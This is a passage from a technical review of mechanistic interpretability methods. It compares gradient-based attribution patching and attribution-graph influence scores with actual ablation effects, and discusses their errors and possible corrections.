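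Zhang and Wang use the absolute value of $c$ to flag scores that may be unreliable. This discards the sign of $c$, which distinguishes attenuation from underprediction.

### A logistic example

The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns a logit difference between two possible answers into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.500, and a difference of 2 gives 0.881. Suppose the metric is this probability, and a patch moves the logit difference from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0.

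| Move | Realised change | Gradient prediction | Realised ÷ predicted | Half the curvature | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +0.381 | +0.500 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.119 |
| 2 to 0 | −0.381 | −0.210 | 1.81 | −0.160 | −0.011 |

The two patches connect the same two points, but their errors go in opposite directions. The curve is steepest at 0 and much flatter at 2, so a gradient taken at 0 overestimates the effect and one taken at 2 underestimates it. For any curve whose slope only increases or only decreases, the direction of the error depends on which run the researcher takes the gradient in.

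For a real component such as an attention head, reversing the patch also changes the run around it, because the rest of the network now processes the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. The reversed patch therefore follows a different curve rather than the original curve in reverse.

The move from 0 also shows that the half-curvature term can account for none of the linear estimate's error. The logistic function has zero curvature at 0, where it switches from bending upwards to bending downwards, so that term is zero and the whole error is in the remainder.

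An ablation usually starts from a run in which the model is confident of the right answer, where the curve of probability against logit difference is nearly flat. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 0, the probability falls by 0.482, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.071, about a seventh of the true value. Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, so using it as the metric removes this source of curvature.

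The choice of metric may matter less in practice than in the example. Zhang and Wang scored 128 neurons in a late layer of Pythia-410M with several metrics. The average error was 33% for a raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the probability or its logarithm, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the curvature for those neurons evidently arose before the final softmax.

### Gradients at the midpoint

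A gradient taken halfway between the two values is much more accurate. In the example, the slope at 1 predicts a change of 0.393, only 3% too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this holds generally when one replaces the whole state at a point in the network. The curvature term disappears, leaving only an error of third order in the size of the change.

They also consider test sets that contain every pair of prompts in both directions. Averaged over such a set, the ordinary gradient's curvature term also cancels, because one direction overpredicts by about as much as the other underpredicts. The remaining error should be about twice the midpoint's, with the opposite sign. The logistic example comes close. The average of 0.500 and 0.210 is 0.355, which is 0.026 too small, while the midpoint prediction is 0.012 too large.

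Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the prediction in thirteen language models by replacing the final state of the residual stream, after which only the last normalisation and the unembedding remain. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio between them was −0.52. The median midpoint error was small, between 0.05% and 3.8% depending on the model.

Averaging can hide errors in individual scores. In the logistic example, one score is 31% too large and the other 45% too small, but the average prediction over both directions is within 7% of the average effect. A study that includes every pair in both directions could therefore find a good match on average even if the scores were poor on every prompt. The errors are only guaranteed to cancel where the replaced state carries everything about the input that the output depends on, so they may not cancel for a single head in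 the middle of a network.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares the current position's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. A softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that token's weight is a logistic function of how well the key matches the query, so the same errors occur on a larger scale.

Suppose one token's match is 6 above the level that would give it half the attention, so its weight is 0.998. If a patch moves the match to 6 below that level, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.030, which is more than 30 times too small. If a patch instead raises the match from that level to 6 above it, the gradient overestimates the change. It predicts a rise of 1.5, but the weight rises by only 0.498 and cannot exceed 1.

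Kramár and colleagues documented the underprediction in Pythia-12B in 2024. They gave the model a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, then replaced individual queries, keys, values and head outputs with those from a prompt about Beijing. They compared each component's rank by actual effect with its rank by score. The scores ranked many queries and keys far too low, often those whose replacement changed the attention weights most. Most of these errors disappeared when they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, which is good evidence that saturation had caused them.

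### Cancellation between routes

A component can affect the output through several routes that nearly cancel, so a small error in the gradient's estimate of one route can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a neuron directly adds 5.0 to the metric and later layers respond by subtracting 4.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient is exact for the direct route but overestimates the response by 10%, it predicts a total of 0.05, a tenth of the true value. If it underestimates the response by 10%, it predicts 0.95, almost twice the true value. Estimates for components with strong self-repair are especially prone to these errors.

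Kramár and colleagues tested for cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the balance between routes. This recovered three neurons in Pythia-12B that had large effects but very low scores. Their direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit well with cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the ratio of 0 fits only if two indirect routes were cancelling each other. The problem also tended to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduced it.

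### Flat gradients and softmax redistribution

The gradient is exactly zero in some places. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so if a patch raises its input from −1 to 3, the gradient predicts no change, but the output rises by 3. If a patch lowers the input from 3 to −1, the gradient predicts a fall of 4, but the output falls by 3. As shown earlier, the KL divergence has the same problem for every component at once. To address zero gradients, EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching, averages gradients over several points between the two runs.

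Softmax redistribution looks similar but is a different kind of disagreement. Since attention weights add up to 1, reducing one token's weight increases the others. If a head's output is the weighted average $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ of the tokens' values, its slope with respect to the match of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o).$$

A token whose value is close to the average therefore gets almost no gradient, however much attention it receives. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.45 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0. The output is 0.90. If the head stops attending to one of the first two tokens, most of the freed weight goes to the other, and the output only falls to 0.82. If it stops attending to both, the output falls to 0.

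As Zhang and Wang describe it, Edin and colleagues found that this redistribution makes gradient scores systematically too low, and their method, GIM, removes the responsible term from the gradient. But in the example, the low gradient for one token roughly matches the effect of making the head ignore that token alone, and underestimates only the effect of removing both. So softmax redistribution mainly explains why gradient scores underestimate joint ablations rather than single ones.

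Zhang and Wang's tests mostly support this reading. GIM predicted the effect of patching single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching did for 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, which used 20 prompts and included all heads instead of only the most important ones, GIM lowered the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

### Normalisation and large patches

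Layer normalisation gives an example of attenuation. As before, the stream is (3, 4) and the metric is its first coordinate after division by its length. A patch replaces the whole stream with (4, −3). Both vectors have a length of 5, so the metric rises by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient estimate is 0.8, four times the actual change. It is too large because it extrapolates from the start of the move, where the stream is getting shorter and normalisation therefore amplifies the change.

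The example is extreme, but patches of whole layers or residual streams tend to preserve the stream's length while changing its direction. Kramár and colleagues repeat a suggestion by Nanda to treat the length as fixed when computing the gradient, which gives exactly 0.2 in this example. They expect this to help most with residual-stream patches but did not test it systematically.

### Error rates across models and tasks

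The broadest measurements of these errors are Zhang and Wang's. They patched attention heads in models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B, with the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric. Their main statistic takes the five heads with the largest true effects, averages the absolute errors of their scores, and divides by the range of true effects. For plain attribution patching, the results were:

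| Task | Altered prompt | Models | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Names swapped | 5 | 15–22% |
| Choosing a later year | One random token | 4 | 7–44% |
| Completing a fact | One random token | 5 | 42–69% |

The error varied more between tasks than between models, and it was no lower in the larger models. On facts, it was 52% for Gemma-2-2B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. The type of altered prompt changed with the task, so part of the gap between tasks may come from the random tokens, which can move activations much further than a swapped name.

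These errors are hard to interpret because dividing by the range makes them smaller than errors relative to each head's own effect. If the five largest effects were 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the range were 1.0, predicting zero for all five heads would give an error of 56%. So scores with an error of 50–69% may be no more accurate than predicting zero for every head.

The same scores often ranked the heads fairly well. Zhang and Wang averaged absolute scores over prompts and computed the Kendall correlation between predicted and true rankings of all heads.

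| Model and task | Kendall correlation | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 0.35 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 0.41 | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 0.57 | 18% |
| Pythia-410M, later years | 0.58 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect objects | 0.65 | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small, later years | 0.69 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 52% |

The row with the best ranking also has the largest error in size. Across the seven rows, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is +0.5. Seven rows are too few to conclude that better rankings go with worse size estimates, and one column covers every head while the other covers only five. But the table doesn't support the idea that a high rank correlation implies accurate sizes.

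In GPT-2 Small, the gradient score badly underestimated the effect of L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), one of the heads that detect the repeated name in the John and Mary sentences. Patching this head changed the metric by 0.765, but its score was 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4. It ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by score, so a researcher who checked only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed it. Half the curvature accounts for 0.23 of the missing 0.59 and the remainder for the other 0.36, so the curvature term that Zhang and Wang call dominant was the smaller part of the error for this head.

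### Larger components and larger changes

The typical error depends heavily on what one patches. These are median relative errors from the same study, mostly on factual prompts.

| Component | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention head | 4–7% |
| Neuron, gradient taken after the activation function | 4–6% |
| Neuron, gradient taken before the activation function | 33–35% |
| Whole residual stream after a layer | 42–45% |
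| Whole MLP output (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 46% |

The median error of 4–7% for attention heads is much lower than the top-5 errors. The denominators differ, but the main reason is probably that most heads have little effect on a given prompt, and small effects tend to be nearly linear. The median therefore mostly describes heads that researchers would have little reason to study.

Errors were several times larger for whole layers and residual streams than for single heads, as the Taylor formula predicts for larger displacements. This makes the large underpredictions that McCann found for the layers of Pythia-70m less surprising. At the other extreme, Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between scores and effects.

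The replacement value matters for the same reason. In five comparisons on attention heads, the median error was 9–19% for zero ablation and 5–17% for replacement with activations from another prompt. Zero ablation had the larger error in four of the five. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% for changing one random token and 18% for zeroing. Someone who validates gradient scores against mild patches and then uses them to predict zero ablations should expect larger errors.

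### Local curvature and network curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that the component's own nonlinearity doesn't help predict it. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of the activation function, $f''(z)$, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to the same input. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ to correct the scores gave errors above 750%, far worse than the uncorrected scores.

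The comparison is less informative than it seems, because it leaves out a factor. If a neuron with input $z$ outputs $a = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The activation function's curvature affects the metric only after it is multiplied by $dM/da$, which measures how strongly the metric responds to the neuron. This factor varies enormously between neurons and can be positive or negative, so comparing the total with $f''(z)$ alone would give a low correlation even if the network after the neuron were linear.

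The error rates above suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. Kramár and colleagues note that replacing a neuron's input is the same intervention as replacing its output with the matching value, so the actual effects are identical. The estimates differ only in whether they have to approximate the activation function linearly. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% when they did and 6% when they did not. A researcher can avoid most of this error without extra computation by taking the gradient with respect to the neuron's output.

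Zhang and Wang's conclusion is safer for attention heads. They patched the heads' outputs, which have no activation function of their own, so any curvature must come from later in the network. Earlier heads should then have less accurate scores, since more of the network follows them. In GPT-2 Small, the estimated rate at which curvature changes along the patch did fall from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but in Gemma-2-2B it showed no clear trend with depth.

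### Two robot models with opposite results

Gradient scores can work much better in one model than in another that does the same job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared attribution patching with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which both turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects that were not in the scene, and removing the text entirely. It then restored the clean attention output of one layer at a time in the module that generates movements, and measured the squared error between the predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration.

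| Model | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| π0.5 | 0.097 | 0.089 |

Gradient scores ranked the effects almost perfectly in GR00T but were useless in π0.5. The paper says the GR00T scores also closely match the size of the effects, but it reports only correlations and no slope.

In π0.5, the scores were too small for most layers, and the worst errors occurred when a direction was reversed. In four layers, the gradient predicted a tiny increase in the metric (0.0002 to 0.0013), while patching reduced it by roughly 0.05 to 0.35. These scores had the wrong sign and were dozens to hundreds of times too small. The paper suggests that only reversing a direction triggers a threshold or saturation effect.

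The results on depth are harder to reconcile. For the other four alterations, scores tracked the effects reasonably well in early layers but fell further short in later ones. Yet the paper also reports that the gap was most pronounced in early layers, and attributes this to the amount of nonlinear computation that follows them. Both findings could be true if reversed directions account for the early errors. But then the explanation would not cover the other four alterations, whose scores got worse as fewer layers remained.

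We can't tell from this study why the two models differ. They bring language into the movement module in different ways, but they also differ in size, training and pretrained parts. Another possible cause is a mismatch between the score and the intervention in π0.5, which the small-step check described earlier would test for.

### Which direction is more common

Where the direction of the error is known, gradient scores usually underpredict the effect of ablation. They do so for L4H11, most layers of π0.5, the layers of Pythia-70m, the saturated queries and keys in Pythia-12B and, on average, the edges that Méloux and colleagues ablated in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang write that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, although L4H11 is the only case they describe in detail. One reason to expect underprediction is that ablations often start from runs in which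 the model is confident and many of its attention weights are saturated.

But researchers have mostly looked for underestimates. Kramár and colleagues searched for important components that the scores had missed. They did not count overestimates, and they state that they have no evidence on how closely the scores match the sizes of the ablation effects. Zhang and Wang report absolute errors, which don't show whether a score was too high or too low.

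Some of their scores on factual prompts were probably too large or had the wrong sign, given that the top-5 error reached 69%. A score that has the right sign but is too small can't be off by more than the effect itself. Such scores could produce a 69% error only if the five largest effects averaged at least 69% of the range, which would require five heads of similar importance.

None of these studies reports a calibration slope for full-sized patches across a representative set of components, so the share of gradient scores that are too large is unknown. The studies do show that gradient scores often underpredict the effect, sometimes enormously. Shrinking every gradient score by a fixed factor, as one might with direct contributions, would therefore increase many of the largest errors.

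## Attribution graphs: influence scores that predict order better than size

Attribution patching summarises all the computation after a component in a single slope. An attribution graph keeps more of the structure by dividing the computation on one prompt into features and the links between them. Its influence scores combine all the routes from one feature to another into one number. The published tests compare these scores with ablation effects mainly through correlations, partly by choice and partly because the definition of influence makes this unavoidable.

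### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues take the sparse features in their replacement model from a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. On text where an 18-layer research model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, the largest replacement model chose the same top token as that model only half the time.

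To study a single prompt, they therefore build a more exact local replacement model. They add back, as a constant, the part of each MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that they match only on that prompt, since the added constants are specific to it.

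The only remaining nonlinearities are in the features. Each feature sums its inputs, and its activation is that sum if the sum exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The edge $e_{ts}$ is the part of target $t$'s sum that comes from source $s$. The graph also contains nodes for the token embeddings and the added constants, which have no incoming edges.

As before, influence is the sum over paths of every length, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$, with the rescaled edges

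$$A_{ts} = \frac{|e_{ts}|}{\sum_u |e_{tu}|}.$$

When the graph contains several possible output tokens, a feature's overall influence is its average influence on their logits, weighted by their probabilities.

### Why influence has no units or sign

Take a graph with three nodes. Feature X sends +2 to feature Y, Y sends +3 to the output, and X also sends +1 to the output directly. Y has only one input, so that edge becomes 1. The output's two edges become 0.75 and 0.25. With targets as rows and sources as columns, in the order X, Y, output,

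$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.75&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

No path has three steps, so the series stops at $A^2$. The bottom row of $B$ gives X an influence of 1 on the output and Y an influence of 0.75.

Changing the scale or signs of the output's edges leaves both scores unchanged but changes the effect of ablation. The table applies when Y's activation stays proportional to its input.

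| Edge from Y | Edge from X | Output | Influence of X / Y | Effect of ablating X | Effect of ablating Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 4 | 1 / 0.75 | −4 | −3 |
| +30 | +10 | 40 | 1 / 0.75 | −40 | −30 |
| +3 | −1 | 2 | 1 / 0.75 | −2 | −3 |
| −3 | +1 | −2 | 1 / 0.75 | +2 | +3 |

In the top two rows, influence does equal something measurable, the fraction of the output that disappears. This holds in general if every edge is positive and every feature responds in proportion to its input. Let $f_t$ be the fraction of node $t$'s activation lost when source $s$ is ablated. Each input to $t$ shrinks by the fraction that its own source lost, so

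$$f_t = \sum_u A_{tu} f_u, \qquad f_s = 1.$$

Solving this forward from the source gives $f_t = B_{ts}$, so in this special case influence is a calibrated prediction of the relative change, with a slope of 1.

Cancellation breaks the match. For a source with only a direct edge to the target, the relative change in the target's input is $|e_{ts}|/|\sum_u e_{tu}|$, while its influence is $|e_{ts}|/\sum_u|e_{tu}|$. The relative change is larger by a factor of

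$$\frac{\sum_u |e_{tu}|}{\left|\sum_u e_{tu}\right|}.$$

Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source and −8 from another, so its input is 2. The negative source has an influence of 0.44, but removing it raises the input to 10, an increase of 400%. The positive source has a larger influence (0.56), but removing it can only switch the feature off, a fall of 100%. The factor relating influence to effect also differs between targets, so even a perfect graph would not put effects on different targets in exactly the right order.

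### Anthropic's ablation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence in two ways, each on 20 prompts. To test effects on the output, they ablated each feature and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation. They then computed the average log-log Pearson correlation between this divergence and each of three predictors. Influence had the highest correlation, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation, so counting indirect paths improved the prediction.

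The result can't show calibration, because the divergence is not measured as a fraction of anything. The divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If influence were exactly proportional to that change, a log-log plot of divergence against influence would have a slope of about 2, and the correlation could still be 1.

For effects between features, they ablated each feature and recorded the activations of later features. They divided the absolute value of each change by the target's original activation, which is the appropriate comparison for the special case above. The Spearman correlation between influence and this relative change was 0.72. Their scatter plots show few pairs with high influence and no effect, or with low influence and a large effect. Relative change and influence are both fractions here, so a calibration slope would have been informative,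 but they report only the rank correlation.

The ablation itself is unusual because one feature writes to many layers. Simply subtracting its write at every layer could count the same effect twice. If its write at layer 2 helps produce what the MLP at layer 3 does, removing the first write already removes part of the second. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers. In the test between features, the range runs from the layer $i$ where the feature reads to layer $i+2$.
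2. Take the MLP outputs in that range from the unchanged run and subtract what the feature writes to each of them.
3. Hold those outputs fixed and let the later layers recompute, while keeping the original attention patterns.

This prevents double counting but removes only part of the feature, because what the feature writes after layer $i+2$ stays in place. It also blocks indirect effects inside the range, since the MLP outputs there cannot change. Influence includes both the later writes and these indirect effects, so even if the graph described the model perfectly, measured effects would often be smaller than influence implies, and by different amounts for different pairs.

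The correlation of 0.72 is also biased in the other direction, because it mixes direct and indirect links, and some of it comes from direct links that could hardly have failed the test. Ameisen and colleagues warn that direct links between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. The edge is the product of what the source writes and what the target reads, and ablation removes exactly what the source writes. If the last patched layer is the one where the target reads, the ablation is guaranteed to confirm the link. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising a token's logit. Ablating A will lower B almost automatically, so only the effects on C and the token test the graph.

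Freezing attention hides another kind of error. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows "Sally" features leading to the "Sally" logit, but not why the model attended there. Erasing the earlier "Aunt" could redirect attention and stop the model from predicting "Sally", but the graph would show little influence from that word. A test that keeps the original attention pattern would also miss the error.

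Their case studies also suggest that ablating a feature often does less than its place in the graph would suggest. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, rather than to zero, to change the model's predictions noticeably. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the activation of a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer. Setting it to −5 times its original value, which is six times the change an ablation makes, had a visible effect. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of the mechanism, and note that this feature acts alone and indirectly, while similar groups contain up to six features. They also generally chose the range of layers with the largest effect, so these case studies can confirm the direction of an effect but not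 its size.

### Size errors in the replacement model

Going back to the signed edges and simulating the ablation in the local replacement model might recover the sizes. Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test. They made the same change to the original model and its local replacement at a single token position, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. The changes they made were along random directions, along directions that features read, or produced by altering an earlier feature.

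One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the original model's change, then predicting no change at all would score 1. The two figures together also say something about size. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity and $r$ the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the real one. The error is then

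$$r^2 - 2rc + 1.$$

With $c = 0.8$, an error of 0.4 means that $r$ is either 1.0 or 0.6. Both reported figures are rounded averages, but they suggest that the typical size after one layer was either right or moderately too small.

Agreement got worse with each further layer. The direction deteriorated gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on size potentially catastrophic, and it was worse for transcoders with more features. The two measures can differ widely. Under the formula, if the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 but the replacement's change is five times too long, the error is 20, far worse than predicting no change.

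They suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the error. When a change lengthens the residual stream, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement still divides by the old one, and the difference can compound over many layers. This explanation is consistent with the error affecting size more than direction, but they did not test it by letting the denominators vary.

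Another possibility is that the replacement reaches the same outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. Training specifically favors this in cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that they can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, using a small logical task where the true circuit is known. If the real model computes C from B and B from A, but the transcoder computes C directly from A, the graph will give B no influence on C, even though ablating B in the real model would remove C completely.

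Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. The separate transcoders were not clearly more accurate. Their directions agreed with the original model about as well as the cross-layer version's did. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it grew slightly faster in the largest transcoders.

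### A replication on image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested influence scores in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream at each of 16 layers, then built graphs that each explain the input to one chosen feature at one step.

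They validated 86 graphs, which came from their case studies and so are not a random sample. In each graph, they selected the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. They ablated each one in the original model, at one position, and measured the absolute change in the input to each of the other 29. That gives 870 ordered pairs per graph, but at most half can have an effect because effects only run from earlier layers to later ones. They left out pairs where both the influence score and the measured change were practically zero.

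| Stream of the explained feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman (range) | Mean Pearson (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 (0.35–0.90) | 0.77 (0.61–0.91) |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 (0.32–0.73) | 0.74 (0.37–0.93) |

Mazur and colleagues consider the image result comparable to Anthropic's 0.72 but note that the tests differ. Their test was harder because attention and normalisation could respond to the ablation, and because all the features had high influence, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers a correlation. They also left effects in raw units instead of dividing by the target's original input. Influence is closer to a prediction of relative change, so this probably added scatter between strong and weak targets.

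They explain the gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations by the shape of the scatter plots. A few pairs with high influence also had large effects, and these dominated the Pearson correlation. Pairs with the same low or moderate influence score often had effects that differed by a factor of ten or more, which lowered the Spearman correlation. The scatter was wider in the text graphs, where the median Pearson exceeded the median Spearman by 0.20, compared with 0.09 in the image graphs.

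Mazur and colleagues attribute the order of pairs with similar influence to noise, but a single prompt with a fixed seed has no sampling noise. Some of the scatter may come from rounding, since the model stores numbers to only two or three significant digits. The rest must come from effects that influence misses, such as changes in attention, or from the way influence handles signs and thresholds. Whatever the cause, a researcher could use these scores to find the strongest links but not to estimate the effect of an ordinary one.

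Explaining more of a feature's input did not guarantee a better ranking. Image graphs had a higher rank correlation than text graphs, even though feature nodes accounted for only 46% of the explained input after pruning, compared with 84% in text graphs. Error terms carried another 30% in the image graphs. On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 doubled the size of the pruned graph and raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.658 to 0.691. With the same method, the mean correlation was 0.62 for the related model FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 for SD3.5-medium, so the result holds for other image generators but is somewhat weaker.

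The study also compared the graph with ways of choosing features that need less computation. When prompted for "a white stop sign", FLUX often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red along with three others, chosen by different rules, on 8 prompts with 30 random seeds each. Choosing the three from the graph produced the requested colour in 82% of images, compared with 77% for choosing features that tend to be active alongside the red feature and 56% for suppressing the red feature alone. The difference between 82% and 77% was not statistically significant, but suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often (14% against 22%). On the two other generators, the graph had a larger advantage in colour (82% against 63% and 66% against 41%), counting only images that were red to begin with.

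These interventions multiplied activations by −80, so they don't show what an ordinary ablation would do. Another experiment shows why the signs of edges matter. One text feature, active on the word "dog", had negative edges to features for cats. Strongly reversing it on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both at lower strengths produced 13. Influence would treat the negative edges as positive, and the separate effects of the two interventions did little to predict their joint effect.

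### Comparing components in the same layer

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) builds a graph from a model's own attention heads and MLPs, without training a replacement model. It treats each one as a lookup that compares the residual stream with a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of values. Keeping those weights as they were in the original run makes the rest of the calculation linear.

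They scored how strongly each component affects the lookups of later ones. For a later MLP, the score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the inputs of the MLP's neurons. For a later head, the score is the spread, across token positions, of the amounts that the component adds to the head's match scores, because adding the same amount to every match score leaves attention unchanged. Each component's total is the sum of its scores over all later heads, or over all later MLPs, on 1,000 pieces of text.

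They tested the scores in five Pythia models by removing a component's output from the input to either later heads or later MLPs. They then measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on 200 other sentences.

| Model | Components | Heads: within layer / pooled | MLPs: within layer / pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
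| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.87 |

The within-layer figures are Spearman correlations calculated separately for each layer and then averaged. Chen and colleagues consider this the stricter test because components in the same layer feed into the same later components. In a 24-layer model, a component in the third layer feeds into 21 later layers, while one in the 22nd feeds into only two. Earlier components therefore tend to have higher total scores, and removing them disturbs more of the network. Pooling the layers could inflate the correlation, as it probably did for the image classifier VGG11.

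Depth did not inflate the results much in these models. The within-layer correlation was higher than the pooled one in seven of the ten comparisons. Predictions were more accurate for MLPs, probably because the score directly measures the disturbance to their neurons, whereas a change in match scores affects the output only by changing where heads attend.

The within-layer correlations are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of components. Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which makes the order of the effects easier to predict. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for the correlations. The lowest figure in the table for the smallest model is 0.72. If the scores were unrelated to the effects, a correlation based on five points would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average over the 11 layers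 tested in that model would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

As with influence, these results concern the order of the effects, not their size. The scores are in the units of match scores or neuron inputs, and the effects are in perplexity, so a slope of 1 would have no special meaning. The test supports the idea that edge strengths are informative, but it used only direct links, so it doesn't show whether adding up paths gives the right total.

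Chen and colleagues added up paths when they traced GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John and Mary task, but the totals did not always reflect a component's role in the task. Heads in the first layer ranked near the top both on ordinary prompts and on control prompts in which no name was repeated. For example, among the inputs to the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, a head that detects the repetition supplied 4.4% of the credit on ordinary prompts and 0.2% on the controls, while one first-layer head rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer heads act like a bias, contributing much the same on every prompt. If so, replacing their outputs with those from a control prompt should change little despite their high scores, whereas zeroing them could seriously impair the model's performance.

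## Correcting the scores, and deciding which ablations to run

Anyone who needs the size of an effect has to correct the scores or run the ablations. Ablating one component on one prompt takes only one forward pass, so a correction is only worth using if it takes much less compute than ablating the same components. Some published corrections take more compute than the ablations they would replace.

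### Following the slope along the patch

Integrated gradients, a method originally for attributing predictions to inputs, estimates the average slope along the patch from several points instead of using only the slope at the start. With $F(t)$ defined as before and $S$ evenly spaced points,

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 F'(t)\,dt \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} F'\!\left(\frac{k-\frac12}{S}\right).$$

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass.

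Zhang and Wang instead add the half-curvature term from the Taylor expansion to the gradient score:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \delta\cdot\nabla_a M + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The formula uses only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which avoids computing the full Hessian $H$, which can be enormous. One backward pass gives the gradient, its dot product with $\delta$ gives a single number, and differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. A multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps, repeats the calculation at the start of each one and adds up the results. The bound on its error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

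The logistic example from earlier shows how much these methods can help. If a patch lowers a logit difference from 4 to 0, the predicted changes in probability are:

| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.071 |
| One Hessian step | −0.207 |
| Five Hessian steps | −0.481 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.482 |
| Actual change | −0.482 |

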